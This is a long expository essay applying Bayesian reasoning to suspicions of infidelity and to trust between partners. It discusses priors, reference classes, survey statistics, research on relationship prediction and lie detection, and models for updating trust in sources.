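The likelihood ratio is 10 in every row, so the conclusions differ only because the priors do. A woman who starts at 1% should conclude that her partner is probably not cheating, while one who starts at 20% should conclude that he probably is. Finding the underwear makes cheating more likely than not only if the prior is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

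Silver concedes that it is hard for the woman to be objective about the prior once she has found the underwear, and that ideally she would have set it beforehand. Few people estimate the probability of a partner's infidelity in advance, so she has to work out what she would have thought yesterday while she is upset about what she found today. A figure from research helps because her alarm cannot affect it.

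### Subjective and objective answers

Philosophers call the question of where priors should come from "the problem of the priors." *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017), a post on a mathematical philosophy blog, sorts Bayesians by the principles they accept besides the probability laws.

Radical subjective Bayesians require little more than consistency, so a woman who starts at 1% and a woman who starts at 60% may both be rational. Moderate subjective Bayesians add the Principal Principle, under which a person who knows the objective chance of an event, and nothing else that bears on it, should have a credence equal to that chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair, for example, should be 50% confident of heads. Objective Bayesians also accept the Principle of Indifference, under which a person whose evidence favours none of several possibilities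 should give them all the same credence. A group of philosophers argued in 2015 that the moderate position is inconsistent because the Principal Principle entails the Principle of Indifference, but the post disputes their argument.

The woman can't get Silver's 4% directly from any of these principles. If there is such a thing as the chance that this particular man cheated this year, nobody knows it, so she can't apply the Principal Principle. The 4% is a frequency among other people's spouses. She can get a number from the Principle of Indifference, but it depends on how she lists the possibilities. If she lists "cheating" and "not cheating", each gets 50%, and finding the underwear raises the probability of cheating to 91%. If she lists "not cheating", "cheating with a colleague", "cheating with a friend" and "cheating with a stranger", the probability of cheating starts at 75%. She could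 also divide "not cheating" into three possibilities and start at 25%.

Objective Bayesians can reply that indifference applies only to what her evidence leaves open, and that her evidence includes what she knows about marriages in general. This brings them close to Silver's procedure, but her starting probability then comes mostly from the research rather than from indifference.

Subjective Bayesians offer a different defence, that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose the women who began at 1% and 20% each find a second clue, as strong as the underwear and independent of it. Their probabilities rise to 50% and 96%, and a third such clue raises them to 91% and over 99%. This is reassuring for a scientist who can keep collecting data, but a spouse seldom finds three independent clues of that strength, and the two women would probably disagree about the likelihoods as well.

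The subjective answer also makes it hard to say what is wrong with the jealous husband, as long as his other credences fit his 90%. Silver doubts that anyone can be perfectly objective, but he denies that all priors are equally good. He considers the most objective people to be those whose predictions turn out to be the most accurate. That standard suits a forecaster, who makes hundreds of predictions and sees the results, but a wife has one husband and may never learn whether she was right about him. She can ask how often people in marriages like hers would be right if they started from the same figure, but she then has to decide which marriages are like hers.

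### Which group he belongs to

The same person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference-class problem. *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints a classic statement of it from 1876. Venn, an English logician, starts with the statistic that eight out of ten men aged fifty will live eleven years more, from which one might infer something about John Smith, aged fifty. He then supposes that we start with only Smith and have to find the right group ourselves. Smith also has a trade, a home town and a state of health, and men who share his trade die at a different rate from men who share his home town or his state of health.

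Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main accounts of probability, including subjectivist ones, have their own versions of this difficulty. Many philosophers have treated it as a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. Radical subjectivism lets the woman choose any credence, but if she wants statistics to guide her choice, she still has to pick a group.

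Wendy Wang's *Men With Prestigious Jobs Are More Likely to Cheat* reports that in 2021 and 2022, 13% of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were or had been married said they had had sex with someone other than their spouse while married. The figure comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey.

| Group | Share who reported extramarital sex |
|---|---|
| All men | 11% |
| Men in high-prestige jobs, such as physicians and college professors | 18% |
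| Men in upper-middle-prestige jobs, such as schoolteachers and police officers | 7% |
| People with a college education / without one | 10% / 15% |
| Regular worshippers / people who rarely or never attend | 8% / 18% |
| Currently married / divorced or separated | 7% / 34% |

These figures cover a person's whole married life so far, so the woman can't directly substitute one for Silver's yearly 4%. But if yearly rates differ between occupations in the same proportions, the prior would be about 6.5% for a college professor and 2.5% for a schoolteacher, and finding the underwear would raise these to 41% and 21%. It would be odd if her husband's move from a school to a university nearly doubled how much she should suspect him.

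A common rule is to use the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. The members of a narrower group are more like the husband, but there are fewer of them. Wang could not give a rate for men who stay at home to look after children, because the survey included too few of them. The woman can't solve this problem by multiplying the separate effects of being a graduate, a professional and a churchgoer, because those groups overlap.

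The group also has to come from the right period. *Ever wondered how common infidelity is and who's actually cheating* (Deseret News, 2025) reports that the share among men of this age fell from 21% in the 1990s to 11% in 2021–2022. The survey moved partly online in the same years, which Wang says may complicate the comparison. The woman must also decide what counts as cheating. *Is Infidelity Predictable?* (Vowels, Vowels and Mark, 2021) cites estimates of lifetime infidelity from 20% to 52%, depending on how researchers define and measure it. Some definitions include flirting or an emotional connection, which would not explain the underwear.

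The most relevant group seems to be her own husband's past years. Suppose they have been married for ten years and she knows of no affair. Counting only those years would give a starting probability of zero, which no later clue could change. Ignoring them would also be a mistake, because the same people probably do much of the cheating year after year. If every spouse instead had a separate 4% chance of cheating each year, 34% would cheat within ten years. That is well above what people report in surveys, although some people lie to interviewers.

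Suppose, for illustration, that one spouse in five has a 20% chance of cheating in any year and that the others never cheat. Then 4% of spouses cheat in a given year, the figure Silver uses, and about 18% cheat at least once in ten years. If the woman knew for certain that her husband had been faithful for ten years, her prior that he would cheat in the eleventh would be about 0.5%, and finding the underwear would raise the probability only to 5%.

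In fact she knows only that she hasn't noticed anything. If she would notice an affair in half of the years when there was one, her prior should be 1.6%, and finding the underwear raises her probability to 14%. A clean record is therefore evidence of a husband's fidelity only to the extent that his wife would have noticed an affair. These figures depend on the assumed mix of spouses, which nobody has measured for her purposes, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

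A couple who ask about their chances of divorce face the same choice of groups, and their answer may also affect whether they divorce.

### How well general facts predict particular couples

If researchers could combine enough facts about a person, the choice of group would matter less, because the prediction would take all of the person's groups into account at once. Psychologists have tried this with random forests, a machine-learning method that averages thousands of decision trees built from random parts of the data. It can find combinations of traits that nobody thought to look for. Its success is usually measured by the share of variance explained, where 0% means the model does no better than guessing the average for everybody and 100% means it is always exactly right.

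In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel studied 163 American undergraduates who attended speed-dating events in 2005 and 187 who attended in 2007. A week or two beforehand, each student answered a half-hour questionnaire on personality, values, well-being and what they wanted in a partner. The models used 182 of these measures for the earlier group and 112 for the later one. Each student had four-minute dates with about twelve people of the opposite sex and rated their desire for each one. The researchers separated how much a person liked their dates in general, how much their dates in general liked them, and how much they liked a particular date beyond what would be expected from the first two.

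The questionnaires explained 4% to 18% of the variance in how much people liked others in general, and 7% to 27% in how much others liked them. The models explained none of the variance in desire for one particular person, although this was the largest of the three parts. Most of their scores were slightly below zero, which means guessing the average would have worked better.

The researchers checked that the method could find such patterns by running it on simulated data in which traits and preferences did interact, and it found them. When they gave the models the students' impressions from just after each date, these explained 16% to 29% of the variance in particular desire. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry with the date, which is unsurprising because chemistry and desire are nearly the same thing and the students rated both on the same form. The students were also young and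 similar to one another, and a more varied group might have sorted itself by age or religion in ways a model could predict.

Researchers have more information about established couples. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples followed for 14 months on average. The main outcome was how satisfied each partner was with the relationship.

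| What the model used | At the start | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own view of the relationship | 45% | 18% |
| Both partners' traits and circumstances | 21% | 12% |

The partner's answers added almost no predictive power beyond a person's own. No combination of measures explained more than 5% of the variance in whether satisfaction would rise or fall. These data give some help in predicting which happy couples will still be happy later, but very little in predicting which couples will change.

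Even the 45% probably overstates how well the models predict satisfaction. The researchers had removed measures of trust, love, intimacy and passion from the predictors, because these may just be other measures of relationship quality. *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (Kim, Joel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 3,439 Americans answered a broad set of common relationship questionnaires. One general factor, roughly how good people felt about the relationship overall, accounted for the vast majority of the variation the answers shared. A contented person who can't remember how often her partner hugged her this week may infer from her contentment that it was often. The models may therefore have predicted satisfaction partly from answers that already reflected it.

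A wife who draws her prior from her own impressions may count one reason for trusting her husband as several. If her marriage feels good, she will tend to remember him as attentive, open and reliable, but these memories may mostly reflect that one feeling.

Vowels and colleagues used random forests to predict infidelity in 891 individuals and 202 couples, recruited mainly online. Among the couples, 17.4% of people reported having had sex with someone else during the relationship. Using 66 variables, including satisfaction, love, desire and relationship length, the model correctly identified 62% of these people and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is about 3, so being flagged raises the probability that someone has cheated from 17% to about 40%. By comparison, Silver gives the underwear a likelihood ratio of 10. Vowels and colleagues concluded that infidelity is "somewhat"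 predictable. Because their models used reports of past infidelity, low satisfaction may have followed an affair instead of preceding it.

If those results carried over to Silver's example, a husband on the list would have a prior of about 11% and one off it about 2%. Finding the underwear would raise those probabilities to 56% and 17%, so the choice of prior would determine whether an affair was more likely than not, though neither figure is close to certainty.

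Watching couples interact may reveal more than giving them questionnaires. Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, studied the emotions of 101 couples during a positive and a negative interaction, and checked two years later whether they were still together. How each partner's emotions varied during the positive interaction, and how closely the two partners' emotions moved together, predicted separation, but their emotions during the negative interaction did not. Only 17 couples had broken up, so this exploratory result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

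In general, a wife who knows nothing unusual about her husband has reason to start fairly near the overall rate and adjust modestly for ordinary facts about him. An unusual fact can justify a larger adjustment. Silver borrows the phrase "broken leg" from the psychologist Paul Meehl for a fact so glaring that it would be foolish to ignore it, whatever the statistics suggest. Examples are that the husband spent the whole year in hospital, or that he cheated on both of his previous wives.

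### Objections to judging a person by a group

Suppose a surgeon learns that his wife has raised her estimate of the chance that he is cheating because men in prestigious jobs cheat more. He might understandably object that he isn't responsible for other surgeons' affairs, and that she would have had the same reason to suspect him however he had behaved. He may add that people who have done the same things deserve the same judgement. Courts recognise a similar principle. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, point out that using a person's group membership to assess guilt is illegal in criminal trials.

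One reply is that all evidence about a person depends on what is true of other people. Silver's 50% and 5% are estimates of how often underwear turns up in the homes of cheating and faithful men. If the wife may not reason from other men, she can't conclude anything from the underwear either. The surgeon could answer that the underwear at least has some connection with what he did, whereas his job would count against him even if nobody had ever found anything. This is a real difference, but it concerns how much each fact proves about him, which a likelihood ratio already measures.

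The wife would still need a prior if she dropped the group rate, and the alternatives may be worse for her husband. From a prior of 50%, the underwear would raise her estimate that he is having an affair to 91%. Most husbands are better off if their wives remember how uncommon affairs are in any one year. The complaint is therefore much weaker against the general rate, which singles nobody out, than against the rate for his occupation.

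The objection to judging a person by a group rate is strongest when people already treat the group badly. A surgeon whose wife suspects him because of his profession faces only her suspicion, and he can work on changing it. Employers, police and partners' families may all make the same estimate about a person because of race or nationality, and the small effects add up. Past unfairness may also have helped to produce the statistics. These are good reasons to be careful about trusting a group rate or acting on it, but none of them shows that the rate is irrelevant to what is true of the person.

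Some of the conflict disappears once the wife knows more. Cao and colleagues note that a base rate can become irrelevant even to someone who cares only about accuracy. Suppose regular worshippers cheat less only because they hold stricter views about marriage. A wife who knows her husband's views in detail should then ignore whether he goes to church. An insurance company must often rely on group averages because it knows little else about a person, but a spouse usually knows a great deal. If she still counts his job against him after ten years of evidence about what he is like, she is probably making a statistical mistake as well as being unfair.

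She might also keep the credence and treat him no differently. Few people would think she was entitled to resent him because of a survey. Some philosophers hold that a belief by itself can wrong the person it is about. If they are right, she could wrong him even while treating him well.

### Condemning others for the same judgement

Cao and colleagues tested how people react when somebody else uses a group rate. They told 199 Americans, recruited online, that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and asked which was more likely to be a doctor. Most American doctors are men, and nurses perform some minor operations, so the Bayesian answer is the man. But 93% of participants answered that the two were equally likely. The participants then read that "person X" had chosen the man. They rated this judgement low for accuracy and intelligence as well as for fairness, with an average of 2.3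 on scales from 1 to 7.

The disapproval didn't extend to every occupation. Participants were also asked whether a man or a woman who had carved up a pig was more likely to be a butcher, and whether a man or a woman who had put out a fire was more likely to be a firefighter. In these cases, at least a third chose the man themselves, and their ratings of person X were close to neutral. In another experiment, about doctors, participants could share 30 cents with person X. They gave 10 cents on average if X had called the man and the woman equally likely, and 4 cents if X had favoured the man.

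The researchers then asked people for their own probabilities about an imagined man and woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. On average, participants gave the man a 69% chance of being the doctor and the woman 30%. Some then learned that the man had performed surgery, and their average for him rose to 86%. Others learned that the woman had, and their average for her rose to 78%. Bayes' rule, applied to each participant's own priors and likelihoods, would have given 88% and 72%. So they used the base rate that the earlier participants had condemned, but gave it a little less weight than the rule required.

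In the last experiment, 348 people first judged how likely it was that someone who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was a pilot. The average was 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. The same people later answered the surgery question, and 79% said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. They rated person X at 3.3, again below the midpoint. Even the people who rated person X most harshly had, on average, given the man a higher probability of being a pilot than the woman.

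The study's design leaves it uncertain whether this apparent hypocrisy is real. In the probability tasks, participants first estimated separately how likely the man and the woman were to be doctors, and most gave the man the higher figure. Each participant then learned what only one of the two had done, so nobody had to give unequal figures for a man and a woman who had done the same thing. Cao and colleagues also suggest another explanation. Both a sexist and a statistician could say that the man is more likely to be a doctor. If participants think sexists are more common, they can infer that someone who says this is probably a sexist. Disapproving of person X is then also a Bayesian judgement, based on a different base rate. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they add that it would not remove the conflict between participants' own estimates and their demand for equal judgement.

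The explanation would apply at least as well between people who know each other. Suppose a friend hears about the underwear and remarks that surgeons do cheat more than most. The wife may agree but still wonder why her friend said so, because people who already dislike her husband are especially likely to bring it up. The surgeon can reason the same way if his wife tells him that the prior probability of his cheating is 6.5%. The number may be fair, but he will ask how likely she would be to work it out if she trusted him.

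## Weighing what someone close to you says and does

Silver could roughly estimate the probabilities in his underwear example because a stranger's underwear can get into a drawer in only a few ways. Most of what spouses learn about each other is vaguer, such as a remark, a silence or a change of habit. No survey records how often faithful and unfaithful husbands start going to the gym, for example, so a wife has to estimate such likelihoods herself.

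### Estimating both likelihoods

Suppose a husband who has always come home by six starts getting home at eight on Thursdays, and his wife becomes suspicious. She should first describe what happened in words that someone who doesn't share her suspicion would accept, such as "He got home at eight three Thursdays running." If she says "He has been sneaking around," she is assuming what she is trying to find out.

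She can then imagine a hundred husbands like hers who are having affairs and estimate how many would begin coming home late one evening a week, perhaps twenty. She has to do the same for a hundred faithful husbands, and might say five. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which would raise a prior of 4% to 14%.

People tend to leave out the second figure in the ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if the suspicion were false. This figure takes more work to estimate because the innocent explanations are numerous and dull. An affair would explain the late Thursdays, but so would a new project or a friend going through a divorce. If the wife learns that his department is short of staff, lateness becomes likely whether or not he is faithful, and it loses nearly all its weight as evidence.

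A denial is weak evidence for the same reason. If 99% of faithful husbands and 90% of unfaithful ones would say no when asked about an affair, hearing "no" lowers her credence from 4% to 3.6%. She may think he would deny it either way. She is nearly right, but that also means she can't count the denial against him.

How much you can infer from what someone leaves out depends on what they usually mention. If they describe their whole day every evening, leaving out lunch with a colleague may mean something, but it means almost nothing if they never talk about lunch.

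Changes of habit can also mislead, because a wife knows so many of her husband's habits. Suppose she would notice a change in any of twenty. Each has a 5% chance of changing in a given month if he is faithful and a 10% chance if he isn't, and they change independently. This month one of them changes. Taken alone, the change has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of an affair. But the other nineteen habits stayed the same, and each was slightly more likely to do so if he is faithful. The ratio for the whole month is about 0.7, so she should suspect him a little less than before.

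### Clues that share a cause

Clues that depend on each other are easy to count twice. Suppose a husband is late home, distracted at dinner and often on his phone, and each of these is three times as likely if he is having an affair as if he is not. If his wife treated the clues as independent, she would multiply the three ratios to get 27 and raise her probability of an affair from 4% to 53%.

But a crisis at work could produce all three clues. In the extreme case they always occur together, in 30% of months when a husband is having an affair and, because of trouble at work, in 10% of months when he is faithful. The second and third clues then add nothing to the first, so the ratio for all three is still 3 and her credence should be 11%. Real cases fall between this extreme and full independence, so after each clue she should ask how surprising the next would be if he were faithful, given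 what she already knows.

Her suspicion can be the common cause of the behavior she counts as evidence. If she has been cold to him for a month, he may be staying out on Thursdays because home has become unpleasant.

Suspicion can also affect how someone describes the evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that he is having an affair, and he lowers his voice on the phone when she walks in. She thinks this is twice as likely if he is having an affair as if he isn't, so she moves to 46%. She can also reasonably think there is about an even chance that he was hiding something, since she has to interpret the lowered voice in light of everything she knows. It would be a mistake for her then to record the episode as "he was being secretive". Secretive behaviour might be ten times as likely in an affair, which would take her from 30% to 81%. But she only inferred the secrecy, partly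 from the 30%, so she would be counting the 30% twice. The mistake is easy to make weeks later, when she remembers a secretive call but not what he actually did.

### How much a guilty look is worth

People without training or equipment are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, although many think they can tell from someone's face or voice. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people had tried to do this. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and correctly classified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

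People therefore judge 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If a wife is 10% confident that her husband is lying about Thursday and he then seems shifty to her, her confidence should rise to about 12%. (Using the overall accuracy of 54% for both lies and truths gives 11.5%.) If he seems honest, it should fall to about 9%. She would need twelve independent impressions of shiftiness to get from 10% to 50%, and her impressions wouldn't be independent, because a man who looks nervous when he tells the truth will probably look nervous every time.

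Bond and DePaulo explain part of this by a double standard. People regard their own lies as small and practical but other people's as wicked, so they expect a liar to look tormented, though most liars feel little torment. An honest person who fears that nobody will believe him may look much more like the stereotype, and the research shows that people do seem more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them. A faithful husband whose marriage depends on his answer is in this position. People also mistake awkwardness for dishonesty. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports a correlation of 0.59, across 153 samples, between how incompetent speakers seemed and how readily people judged them deceptive.

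People judged lies more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, so a wife might do better to listen to what her husband says than to study his face.

Most of the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the effects of this design. If only one statement in ten were a lie, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time, but someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time.

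### Whether knowing the person helps

Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker. A friend or spouse might do better than a stranger because she knows how the person normally talks and can notice when he talks differently. She might also do worse, because closeness makes her confident that she can read him and inclined to believe him. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) reviews evidence for both. In one study of couples, the people most confident that they could read their partners were more inclined to believe them and worse at spotting their lies.

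Morris and colleagues ran their own experiment with 45 pairs of students who had become friends within the previous month. One friend watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips on camera, sometimes showing real feelings and sometimes faking the opposite. The other then watched recordings of the friend and of a stranger, and guessed which reactions were real. The judges were right 61% of the time about their friends and 48% about strangers. If friends are equally good at judging real and faked reactions, 61% gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 15%. This is better than 12%, but still far from grounds for an accusation.

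However, the judges had no reliable advantage in guessing a friend's real feelings when the friend was faking. Their advantage shrank most when the friend was hiding an unpleasant feeling.

The researchers repeated the test five months later. Pairs who felt close had improved from 56% to 66%, but the change was only marginally significant and there were just 25 such pairs. The judges also watched the first month's recordings again, and close friends did no better than they had the first time. Apparently their friends had become easier for them to read, perhaps because the friends were less careful to hide things from them, and the judges hadn't become better at detecting deception.

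People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they detect lies. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, found a correlation of 0.04 between how sure people were and how often they were right, which is indistinguishable from zero. Judges who were closer to the speaker felt surer. When Swann, Silvera and Proske (1995), in *On "knowing your partner"*, asked people whether someone was lying about sexual risks, the participants were quite confident without good reason, since they believed too many of the lies. Cash, Spenard and Russell (2024), in *Examining the role of speaker familiarity and statement practice on deception detection*, found that people judged someone they already knew more accurately than strangers. But they were no more accurate with that person than with a speaker they had got to know only during the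 experiment, although they thought they were.

A happy relationship does not show that partners read each other correctly. Le, Chee and colleagues (2025), in *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate*, recorded 214 couples while each partner asked the other to change something. Satisfaction was higher when the person asking was more honest and when the other partner saw them as more honest, but it did not depend on whether that perception was accurate.

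A wife who knew for certain that her husband had lied would still have to consider why. Morris and colleagues cite diary research in which 44% of the lies people told their friends were meant to please the friend or protect their feelings, and another 19% to avoid conflict. A lie about Thursday is evidence of an affair only to the extent that men having affairs tell such lies more often than other men, who may be avoiding a quarrel or planning a surprise.

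Couples have much more to go on than demeanour, and they seem to make some use of it. Andrews, Gangestad and colleagues compared what 203 young couples believed about each other's fidelity with what each partner admitted. The Independent's *Men 'better than women at detecting infidelity'* reports that men were right 94% of the time and women 80%. But 29% of the men and 18.5% of the women admitted an affair, so men who simply assumed their partner was faithful would have been right 81.5% of the time, and women 71%.

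The women's mistakes were mostly affairs they had missed. The figures imply that they recognised roughly four affairs in ten and wrongly suspected roughly one faithful man in twenty-five. A woman's belief that her partner had cheated would then have a likelihood ratio of about 10, the same as the underwear. The men made false accusations slightly more often than they missed affairs. The percentages don't show what the beliefs were based on, and some people may have known because their partner had confessed. Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies through what others tell them, physical evidence and confessions, often long after the lie.

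One result suggests that people reveal more in how they behave around others than in how they behave when questioned. Pacific Standard's *She's Cheating on Him, You Can Tell Just by Watching Them* describes research in which six observers watched three-to-five-minute recordings of couples doing a drawing task with one partner blindfolded. The observers' ratings of how likely each person was to have been unfaithful correlated moderately with the truth. They were judging how the partners treated each other and had no statements to assess.

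### What a pang of jealousy is worth

A wife may feel that something is wrong without having any particular clue. Her feeling is evidence like any other, and she can ask how often she would have it if her husband were unfaithful and how often if he weren't. The table compares two invented people who both start with a 4% probability of infidelity.

| | Rarely jealous | Often jealous |
|---|---|---|
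| Feels a pang in a month when the partner is unfaithful | 40% | 90% |
| Feels a pang in a month when nothing is wrong | 4% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pang | 10 | 1.5 |
| Credence after a pang | 29% | 6% |
| Credence after a month without one | 2.5% | 1% |

Someone who is often jealous would sense nine affairs in ten, and may remember having been right every time. The feeling is still weak evidence of an affair, because they also have it in most of the months when nothing is wrong. A month without the feeling is stronger evidence that nothing is wrong than a month with it is that something is.

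She can't directly observe how often she feels uneasy when a partner is faithful, but she can estimate it from periods when nothing turned out to be wrong, including in earlier relationships and friendships. She can also ask what else causes the feeling. If it usually follows an argument or a bad night's sleep, and she has just had one, it is weaker evidence of infidelity.

If the unease came from the late Thursdays, she shouldn't count both as separate evidence. But a feeling can also register something she hasn't consciously noticed. Morris and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt more suspicious and less comfortable while watching a liar, even when they went on to judge the liar truthful. Researchers dispute whether such reactions are more accurate than explicit judgements. Either way, she can only decide how much weight to give the feeling by how often such feelings have been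 right before.

Attachment anxiety is a lasting fear that those close to you will reject or abandon you. According to Social Defense Theory, anxious people act as lookouts for their group and should therefore be better at detecting threats, including lies. *Full House of Fears* offers evidence for this from poker players and from people who watched conversations containing subtle clues to dishonesty. Hirschberger reports in *It takes an insecure liar to catch a liar* that people who had cheated on a partner, a group that tends to be insecure, were better at spotting cues to infidelity.

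Lozano (2021), in *Anxious to Detect Deceit?*, argued that the earlier work had not distinguished between anxious people being good at telling lies from truths and their just calling more things lies, which would also catch more of the real ones. Lozano had 254 adults watch twenty people tell one-minute stories and judge which were lying. The more anxious participants were no better at telling lies from truths, but they said "lie" more often whether or not the story was true. Participants low in anxiety called an estimated 59% of true stories lies, compared with 65% for those high in anxiety.

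This is the better test of the ability, since it counts false alarms as well as lies caught, but it is a limited guide to marriages. The participants were judging strangers, and Lozano had told them that it was a detective task. The instruction may be why they called most of the true stories lies, when people in other experiments lean towards belief. On average they couldn't tell lies from truths, so there was little skill for anxiety to improve. Still, the result fits the often jealous person in the table, whose alarms are frequent but not informative.

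### Accurate and biased at once

Research on lies makes people look like poor judges of those close to them, but research on broader judgements, such as how kind or reliable a partner is, is more encouraging. *Through the Eyes of Love* (Fletcher and Kerr, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that earlier writers had often treated as one. Tracking accuracy is how well a person's judgements rise and fall with the truth, and mean-level bias is whether those judgements are too high or too low overall.

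*The unique and combined benefits of accuracy and positive bias in relationships* (Lackenbauer, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of how someone can be both accurate and positively biased. Tom rates himself on four traits, and Mary rates him on the same ones.

| | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Trait 3 | Trait 4 | Average | Correlation with Tom's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's own ratings | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | |
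| Mary, biased and accurate | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Mary, biased and inaccurate | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 | −0.71 |

In both versions Mary rates Tom one point too high on average. In the first she still knows exactly what his relative strengths and weaknesses are, and in the second she is badly wrong about them.

Fletcher and Kerr combined studies of heterosexual couples that compared people's judgements with an outside benchmark. Tracking accuracy was substantial across 98 studies (r = 0.47), and there was a small positive bias across 48 studies (r = 0.09). In the 38 studies that measured both, bias and tracking accuracy were unrelated. *Are we actually any good at guessing our partner's attachment style?* (Dolan, 2026) describes newer research with a similar pattern, in which people detected their partners' insecurities fairly accurately but with bias.

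A correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the benchmark can be wrong, as Tom may be about himself. The bias also changed direction with the subject, and on matters such as love and communication, people judged their partners less favourably than the benchmark indicated. Someone who concludes that her husband doesn't love her much may be making a common mistake.

In Bayesian terms, Mary's habit of consistently rating Tom one point too high resembles a generous prior. Her ratings still rise and fall with his actual traits, which shows that what she has learned about him shapes her opinion. She can rely on her sense that he is kinder than he is punctual, even if he is less kind and less punctual than she thinks. Whether it is good for a couple to idealize each other is a separate question from whether their judgements are accurate.

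### When someone barely changes her mind

A woman who hears that an old friend has behaved badly may hardly change her opinion of him. She may be protecting him, or she may have started with a strong prior in his favor. We can't tell from the size of the change whether her reasoning is motivated or Bayesian.

The likelihood ratio is a better place to look for bias. If she thinks a selfish person is three times as likely as an unselfish one to leave a colleague to pay the bill, she should apply the same ratio when her friend does it, unless she knows something particular that explains it. A strong prior gives her a reason to remain confident in him, but not to treat the act as weaker evidence. She should also give his meanness as much weight as his generosity, since favoring the generosity would be wishful thinking.

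Motivated reasoning should also depend on how much the truth would hurt. Morris and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Anderson in which people said, truthfully or not, whether they found somebody else attractive. Their romantic partners were worse than strangers at telling whether they were lying, especially when they were hiding an attraction. The partners may have been avoiding a painful truth, but someone who is sure that her partner is attracted only to her would miss the same lies simply because she thought them unlikely. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

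Priors do not so easily explain another finding, that close friends were worse than less close ones at reading unpleasant feelings the other was trying to hide, even though the feelings posed no threat to the friendship. Morris and colleagues suggest that friends may be respecting each other's privacy, consciously or not, which would be a motive, though a considerate one. It is also possible that people hide such feelings more carefully from close friends, who would then do worse because they had less evidence, not because they judged it badly.

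### Trusting the person who tells you

Much of what people learn about a friend or spouse comes from somebody else. Its weight then depends on how far they trust the source, and Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, model this. A person receives a message together with an account of how such messages arise. She gives that account a weight of τ, her trust in it, and gives the remaining 1 − τ to some other account. For each hypothesis, the likelihood she should use is a weighted average:

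τ × (likelihood on the stated account) + (1 − τ) × (likelihood on the alternative)

Noor and Yang give the example of a text from a sibling's number asking for money. Suppose a sibling who texts often has a 30% chance of sending one in a given month if in need and a 3% chance if not. For a sibling who hardly ever texts, the chances are 0.3% and 0.03%. In both cases, the text is 10 times as likely if the sibling is in need. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a scammer controls the number and would send the text regardless. The ratio falls to 7.7 for the frequent texter and 1.3 for the other. The second sibling was always so unlikely to send such a text that a scammer is now a serious rival explanation.

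The rule that only the likelihood ratio matters therefore assumes complete trust in the account of where the evidence came from. A wife who receives an anonymous letter or a forwarded screenshot also has to consider whether that account is true.

Someone who thinks "he would say that anyway" is also considering an alternative account, in which he is equally likely to say the words whether or not they are true. Noor and Yang prove that anyone who gives this kind of account some weight will change their beliefs less than they would with full trust. Ward Edwards's participants, who underreacted to the poker chips, may therefore have been Bayesians who did not fully believe what the experimenter had told them about the bags.

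Trust itself should change with experience. If a colleague says that the Earth is flat, it is sensible to think less of his reliability, and experiments suggest that people do revise their trust in this way. The danger is that they end up trusting whoever agrees with them. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, study a model of the process by the philosopher Erik Olsson. In this model a person's credence in a claim, and her estimate of how often a source is right, are both revised after each report. If t is that estimate and the source asserts H, then:

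new P(H) = t × P(H) / [t × P(H) + (1 − t) × (1 − P(H))]

She then raises t if the source said something she already thought likely and lowers it if the source said something she thought unlikely.

In this example, a wife is 10% confident that her husband is having an affair. Her sister-in-law, whom she expects to be right two times in three, tells her about separate incidents that suggest he is. The second and third columns apply Olsson's equations to von Sydow and colleagues' spread of possible reliabilities. The last column treats the affair and the sister-in-law's reliability in a single calculation.

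| Reports of an affair | Credence, revising trust separately | Trust in the sister-in-law | Credence, treating both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| One | 18% | 55% | 18% |
| Two | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| Three | 19% | 41% | 31% |
| Four | 14% | 36% | 36% |

After two reports, the wife thinks that her sister-in-law is wrong more often than right, so each new warning reassures her. A jealous husband who started out 90% sure that his wife was unfaithful would lose trust in anyone who told him she was faithful, until he took their assurances as evidence against her.

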